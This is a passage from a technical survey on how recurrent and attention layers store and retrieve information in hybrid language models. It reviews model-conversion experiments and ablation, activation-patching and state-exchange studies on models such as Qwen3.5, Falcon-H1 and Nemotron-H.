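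exp(q_t · k_j) / η_t

This is the ordinary attention weight. It gives the influence of token j on output t, in units of the value v_j, and does not depend on where the normaliser is placed. Sieber and colleagues had already pointed out this cancellation in 2024.

The state in Mamba-2 can be rescaled in the same way, but this cannot remove forgetting. If two earlier tokens have the same key and the same size of write, the older one has less influence in Mamba-2 under any scaling, by a factor equal to the product of the decay factors between them. In softmax attention, the two tokens have equal influence at any distance, provided that the keys do not encode position. A softmax layer can still give little weight to an old token if the query does not match its key.

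Long-run averages do not depend on the placement either. If all scores are bounded, the normaliser grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the maximal Lyapunov exponent of the recurrence is 0 under both placements, as it is for plain linear attention.

The training experiments of Mongaras and Larson also suggest that the normaliser does not control memory. They removed it and instead divided each output vector by its own length. The loss stayed close to that of softmax on three datasets, and also in models with about 2 billion parameters and on texts of 4,096 tokens. The normaliser apparently serves to keep the output at a reasonable size. Replacing it with a learned gate gave slightly worse results and made training less stable.

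One of Rickenbach and colleagues' experiments seems to support the memory reading more directly, but its result has a simpler explanation. They greyed out pixels in 890 images that a norm-attention model had classified correctly, choosing the pixels by their eigenvalues in the first layer. Removing pixels with eigenvalues near 1 caused about five times as many errors as removing the same number with low eigenvalues. They had expected this because they thought the influence of low-eigenvalue tokens fades quickly. But λ_t multiplies what earlier tokens left in the state, not what token t writes. The simpler explanation is that a low λ_t means a sudden rise in the normaliser, which makes the layer's output at that pixel small, so greying out the pixel should do little harm.

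The eigenvalues may therefore be an easily computed indicator of which tokens matter, and the differences between tasks may well be real. But in attention layers the eigenvalues measure how abruptly the normaliser changes from one token to the next, not how long the layer retains information.

### Replacing softmax in a trained model

Rewriting softmax attention as a recurrent system does not change the model. A more drastic approach is to replace the model's softmax layers with recurrent ones and retrain it. If the converted model behaved like the original, researchers could analyse its fixed-size state and perhaps learn something about the original.

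*Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a conversion, called SUPRA, for transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. SUPRA passes queries and keys through a small added layer, which serves as the feature map, and gives each head a fixed decay factor. It normalises the output to a standard size instead of dividing by the sum of similarities. The researchers then train all the weights together on ordinary text. The table compares Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with its converted version after training on up to 100 billion further tokens, and with a Mamba of the same size that the researchers trained from scratch. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning, and NarrativeQA tests question answering about stories, which the researchers cut off at four lengths.

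| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | NarrativeQA, 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 81.0 | 62.4 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 25.9 | 0.6 |
| Mistral, converted | 77.1 | 34.2 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Mamba | 77.9 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The converted model kept most of its everyday reasoning but lost most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. The MMLU prompts contained five worked examples, and the researchers attribute the loss to linear models' general weakness at learning from examples in the prompt. Mamba's similar score supports this. However, the new training data was probably lower quality than Mistral's own, and the tables include no unconverted Mistral with the same extra training, so the drop does not isolate the effect of removing softmax.

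The converted model kept working on stories of 16,384 tokens, where Mistral failed, but it did not benefit from the extra text because its decay factors make older content fade too quickly. Even the slowest head keeps only about 0.03 per cent of its content after 2,048 tokens, a time constant of 256 tokens. Slower decay lowered scores on short texts and did not substantially improve them on long ones.

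The researchers also tested whether the new layers behave like the old ones by comparing the attention matrices of Mistral and its converted version for every layer and head. The raw matrices differed greatly. Scaling each row to the same total made many of them more similar, but not all, and the researchers conclude that the new matrices do not approximate the originals.

Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model also suggest that conversion works by adapting the rest of the network to a different kind of layer. The original model scored 62.1 on HellaSwag. The converted model scored 57.0 when all its weights were trained, but 33.2 when only the added layers were trained, not far above the 25 expected from guessing.

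*The Mamba in the Llama* describes a conversion that reuses more of the original model. Wang and colleagues copied the matrices that produce queries, keys and values into the corresponding parts of Mamba layers and added new parameters for the decay and the step size. They froze the feed-forward networks, assuming that these hold most of the model's knowledge, and then trained the new layers by distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an old one.

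Wang and colleagues replaced half of the attention layers, then half of the rest, leaving a quarter. After training on at most 20 billion tokens, the models performed about as well as the originals on chat benchmarks. The models could also find a sentence hidden in a text 20 times as long as those used in distillation. But they did not try to reproduce the original attention function, and the remaining softmax layers may account for much of the retrieval.

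### Conversion head by head

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) analysed the original model before choosing what to replace. They applied activation patching to Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer with 1.7 billion parameters, to find the attention heads that matter for retrieving information from long texts. Within a layer, a few heads contributed strongly to the correct answer and many contributed almost nothing. The important heads were mostly in the deeper layers.

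They kept softmax attention in those heads and replaced the others with linear attention. Training used 15 billion tokens over three stages. The first copied the original weights and aligned the new layers with the old ones, the second distilled the whole model, and the third fine-tuned it on long texts.

With seven linear heads for every softmax head, the model matched the long-text performance of a hybrid that replaced three of every four layers. Tan and colleagues also report an improvement of over 69 per cent over the original model on retrieval from texts of 512,000 tokens. This is weak evidence about the replaced heads, because the original was not fine-tuned on long texts. The comparison among hybrids is more informative, since they all started from the same transformer and used the same training setup.

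The finding about retrieval heads applies to the original transformer, because the patching preceded any conversion. The conversion shows that, after retraining, the model can do without softmax in most other heads. It does not show that those heads were already computing something close to linear attention, since they may have contributed little, or other heads may have taken over their function.

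Findings about a converted model's state are harder to apply to the original model. SUPRA's decay factors are a design choice, so a slowly decaying direction in the converted Mistral's state is not evidence of how long the original Mistral retains information. Results about the residual stream may transfer better if the feed-forward networks are unchanged, as in *The Mamba in the Llama*, although even unchanged networks receive different inputs after conversion.

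Head-by-head conversion pairs each linear head with a known softmax head. Researchers could give both heads the same inputs and compare their outputs, then remove the same earlier token from both and compare how the outputs change. Where the two heads agree, the linear head's fixed-size state would be a usable model of what the softmax head reads from its cache.

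## What recurrent and attention layers each do in hybrid models

The recurrent and attention layers in a hybrid model are trained together on the same text and add their outputs to the same residual stream, so researchers can disable or edit one kind of layer and compare the effects within a single model. This avoids a problem that arises when researchers convert a transformer by replacing attention layers with recurrent ones, because it is unclear whether a new layer performs the same function as the one it replaced. However, the layers in a hybrid also adapt to each other during training, so a recurrent layer may learn something different from what it would learn in a purely recurrent model.

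### Removing one kind of layer

The simplest experiment is ablation, which means switching off part of a trained model and measuring what gets worse. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) ablated two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models had to report a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. Retrieval fell to zero in all three when every attention head was switched off while the models generated their answers. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a method meant to help recurrent models, did not restore it.

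Attention has to do the final lookup in retrieval, but recurrent layers may help prepare the keys and values it searches. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but one of their results suggests otherwise. When they switched attention off while the smaller RecurrentGemma read the prompt and turned it back on for the answer, the retrieval score rose from 50.3 to 68.8 per cent. The attention layers were then searching keys and values that the rest of the network had prepared without attention.

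Only a few attention heads seem to matter for this lookup. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes it as two steps. In a list with entries such as "scallops: 50", gather heads first collect each entry at the line break after it, and aggregate heads then find the right line break. In an earlier paper, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), the same researchers disabled the second step in nine heads of the hybrid model Zamba2-7B. This reduced its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, not far above guessing, but its accuracy on tests of stored knowledge stayed at 70 per cent.

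Recurrent layers matter more than attention layers for predicting ordinary text. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed each kind of layer from a Qwen3.5 model and measured the rise in log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text.

| Layers removed | Rise in log-loss, retrieval questions | Rise in log-loss, PG19 books |
|---|---|---|
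| Attention | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Recurrent | 1.5 | 3.7 |

A rise of 5.3 makes the correct text about 200 times less likely, and a rise of 1.5 makes it 4.5 times less likely.

Borobia and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the perplexity of two smaller models on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Attention removed | Recurrent layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
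| Falcon-H1, 0.5 billion parameters | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

The Falcon figures give a fairer comparison of the two layer types than the Qwen3.5 figures, because Borobia and colleagues turned off either attention or Mamba-2 in each Falcon block and kept the feed-forward network. In Qwen3.5 they skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward networks, and the model has 18 recurrent layers but only 6 attention layers. On MMLU, removing either attention or the recurrent component reduced both models to roughly the level of guessing.

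They also removed six random layers from Qwen3.5 in each of five trials. In the four trials that kept layer 0, perplexity averaged 350, which was lower than when the six attention layers were removed. The fifth trial removed layer 0 and reached 204,370. This raised the average across all five trials to 41,154, which makes the attention layers look more dispensable than the other four trials suggest.

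Among single-layer removals, removing attention layer 15 caused the largest drop on two multiple-choice tests, followed by removing recurrent layer 0. In Falcon, the first Mamba-2 layer mattered most. Removing Mamba-2 from the first third of Falcon's blocks lowered its MMLU score from 56.8 to 25.5 per cent, while removing it from the last third lowered the score only to 53.8.

### What ablation leaves open

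A recurrent layer can be essential for reasons unrelated to memory. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied the first three recurrent layers of a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. Silencing their recurrence destroyed retrieval and raised perplexity from 10.6 to 1,059. They then replaced all three layers with a linear map that processes each token separately and so carries no information between tokens. This restored perfect retrieval and lowered perplexity to 44.7. More than two-thirds of the rise in log-loss therefore came from losing a transformation of individual tokens. This may also explain why layer 0 mattered so much in Borobia and colleagues' results.

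Ablation also gives every later layer inputs unlike those in training, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge. Lee and colleagues intervened less drastically on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, keeping all layers running but letting only one kind of layer carry information from a text to the question about it. The table gives accuracy in per cent across six sets of questions.

| Further training | Both pathways | Attention only | Recurrent state only |
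|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning that also practised with attention to the text blocked | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |

The last row shows that the state can hold more than the original 5.1 per cent indicated. Part of the gain may come from the model getting used to a blocked pathway, since training with the recurrent pathway blocked instead also raised the last figure, to 11.3. Either way, the division of labour depends partly on training, and it also depends on the question. With attention only, the original model kept 63 per cent of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text, and 46 per cent when it did not.

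### Exchanging the two memories

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated the memories more cleanly. The researchers ran a model on a context, saved its key-value cache and recurrent states, and deleted one of the two before the model read the question. In one task, the context was a small dictionary, and the model had to return the value for a key. In another, the context contained an instruction to answer in a certain language, and the question was in English. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the nine models.

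| Model | Dictionary, cache only | Dictionary, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 99 | 0 | 1 | 72 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 |

Models with only the cache could often name the language they had been told to use but still replied in English. A persona, such as a pirate, also depended mainly on the recurrent state, except in the two largest Falcon models, where the cache preserved it better.

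The recurrent state seems to keep the gist of a list without its exact items. Qwen3.5-4B processed lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", and then had only its recurrent state to draw on. It wrongly identified related but absent words, such as "sleep", as list items in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for unrelated absent words.

Deleting a memory could itself cause some of these failures, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the value from the cache's context in the language requested in the recurrent state's context. In Falcon-H1-34B, about 72 per cent of answers did. This test provides stronger evidence than the deletions because both memories came from normal contexts.

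Experiments that restore a recurrent state can fail without warning, because much of the public software for hybrid models ignores the restored state when the next input is longer than one token. The model then has no context, and its failure looks like evidence that the state is useless. Afendulev and colleagues found this fault in one of their own models and recommend checking that the restored state changes the output.

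### How recurrent layers build the query

Attention needs a suitable query to find an entry. Zeng and colleagues traced the source of this query using dictionaries of eight pairs and questions such as "What is the value of mango?" They supplied the opening words of the answer so that the value had to come next. When they truncated the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 after successive layers, its answers were no better than guesses until they included softmax layer 19. They then studied recurrent layers 16 to 18, which come just before it.

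Removing the recurrence from these three layers reduced layer 19's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later softmax layers found the answer instead. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the three layers play no part in retrieval.

Copying layer outputs between runs showed the opposite. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, then copied the output of the three layers at the last token from the first run into the second. In 99 per cent of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question in the second run. No other group of recurrent layers had this effect.

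They also tested whether these layers affect the query or the keys. Layer 19 still attended most to the correct entry in every prompt when they computed the keys without the three layers, but in only about half the prompts when they computed the query without them. The recurrent layers therefore mainly shape the query.

The information reaches the query through the hidden state. Copying the three layers' states just before the last token also redirected the answer in 99 per cent of cases, while copying the block's input at the last token never did. The supplied opening was "The value of mango is", followed by a formatting mark, so "mango" came only two tokens before the end and the state did not need to hold the information for long.

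The same function appears in another architecture. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding Mamba-2 layers of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with Gated DeltaNet layers from the smallest Qwen3.5, using linear maps to translate between the models' vectors. Granite answered 92 per cent of questions correctly with the transplanted layers, compared with 1 per cent when its own layers were removed and not replaced. In the smallest Qwen3.5, the first softmax layer that uses the query is layer 15, which was also the most damaging layer to remove in Borobia and colleagues' experiments. Larger models spread the task across more layers. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, transplanting any single group of layers did not redirect the answer, but transplanting several groups together did so in 98 per cent of cases.

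### One two-hop question, layer by layer

To answer some questions, a model must first find a name that the question does not contain. For example, a model may be told that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. When asked where the ball is, it has to find "Alice" and then use that name to find "garden". *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) traces such an intermediate name through Nemotron-H-8B, a 52-layer model with 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 24 feed-forward layers.

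They copied the last token's residual vector from one story into another, one layer at a time. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, who is in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden. If the copied vector already contains the final answer, the model should favour "office". If it contains only "Alice", the remaining layers should look her up in the second story, and the model should favour "garden". The second story also lists Bob, who is in the kitchen, at the position where Alice's location stood in the first, so a vector that points to that position should make the model favour "kitchen". Carol's location, the hall, served as a baseline.

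Kale and colleagues measured the following sequence with stories in which three-letter codes and numbers replaced the names and places:

1. Up to about layer 26, the copied vector has no clear effect of either kind.
2. Around attention layer 29, a linear probe can first identify Alice, and the copied vector begins to favour "garden".
3. Alice's influence grows up to the input of layer 40, the last attention layer. Copying the vector there multiplies the odds of "garden" against "hall" by about 3, and those of "kitchen" against "hall" by only 1.4.
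4. Across layer 40, the pull towards "garden" disappears and "office" gains sharply. The vector now carries an answer, so the later layers no longer look Alice up.

Attention layers account for 95 per cent of the rise in support for the final answer. At layer 40, eight heads reproduce almost all of Alice's influence. The probe can still identify Alice after this layer, so a successful probe does not show that the model can still use that information.

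The copied vector does not determine the outcome by itself. When Alice and the list position pointed to different places, Alice's place ranked first among seven candidates in 39 per cent of cases, compared with the 14 per cent expected by chance.

To test what the recurrent layers contribute before layer 40, Kale and colleagues replaced some of their outputs with outputs from a story about Bob. This weakened the pull towards Alice's location and strengthened the pull towards Bob's. Replacing the outputs of comparison layers strengthened the pull towards Bob's location almost as much but barely weakened the pull towards Alice's. These results are good evidence that the selected layers help carry Alice's name to layer 40, but less evidence that they alone determine which name reaches it.

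This handoff takes place over depth, so it does not show how long any recurrent state holds Alice's name.

### Writing a fact into recurrent memory

Five Mamba-2 layers follow the last attention layer in Nemotron-H-8B. Kale and colleagues tested whether these layers can look up a fact in their own states. At the last token of the question about the ball, they replaced the five layers' states with states from another prompt, which had two versions. One placed Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped their locations. They kept the cache, the question and the vector entering these layers the same.

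In an idealised Mamba-2 layer, the two versions differ under Alice's key by

ΔS ≈ c k_Alice (v_kitchen − v_garden)ᵀ

where c is the decay since the write. A query that matches k_Alice returns the difference between the two values, which pushes the answer towards "kitchen". This is what happened. The exchange multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 on average and raised them in all 200 stories. When the researchers moved the facts to different positions in the list, the answer followed the name more than the position.

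The effect is too small to change most answers. If "garden" was 50 times as likely as "kitchen" before the exchange, it is still about 19 times as likely afterwards. Layer 40's update at the last token normally puts "garden" far ahead. When the researchers omitted that update, the exchange raised the share of stories with "kitchen" as the top answer by 22 percentage points. Afendulev and colleagues' score counted only the model's top answer, which also explains why they found no exact retrieval from recurrent states even though facts can be readable in them.

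Four of seven hybrids showed the effect, with factors from 1.3 to 2.7. RecurrentGemma-9B did not, perhaps because its state is a vector that stores no outer products. But two models with Mamba-2 layers did not show it either, although a smaller model made from one of them did. Nemotron-H-8B showed no effect when the stored values were numbers instead of places. Post-attention lookup is therefore possible in some hybrids, but it isn't a general property of Mamba-2 layers.

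### What the hidden states could explain alone

The language of a reply is the best candidate for an explanation based on hidden states, because in most tested models it follows the state even when the cache comes from another context. Researchers could calculate how much of the difference between the states for two language instructions remains after 1,000 tokens, as with the vector that made RWKV write its story in French. If the state's control over the language fades at the same rate as this difference, a slowly decaying direction probably holds the instruction. Afendulev and colleagues swapped whole states, so they did not identify such a direction.

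For a dictionary question, the hidden states can explain which entry the model looks up but not the value it retrieves. In Qwen3.5, the state before layer 19 determines that the model will search for "mango", while the value "wood" comes from the cache. Time constants add little to this explanation, since almost any eigenvalue not close to zero would preserve a word for two tokens. The two-hop question needs attention even earlier. In all five sequential hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested, the probe's ability to identify the intermediate name improved most across an attention layer.

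Attention also complicates the analysis of the recurrent layers. Those above the first attention layer receive inputs that depend on the key-value cache, which can return old information to a recurrent state after that information has decayed. If a query matches one early token with a score of 10 and all later tokens with a score of 0, the early token keeps at least half of the attention weight until about 22,000 later tokens have arrived. It can therefore keep influencing the recurrent layers above, even if their time constants are only 100 tokens.

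Attention can resupply information from the cache to a hybrid's recurrent state, so the persistence of information there is not evidence of a slow direction. To test whether the state itself retains the information, researchers could block attention to the earlier text, as Lee and colleagues did, and check whether the information then fades at the rate predicted from the transition matrices.
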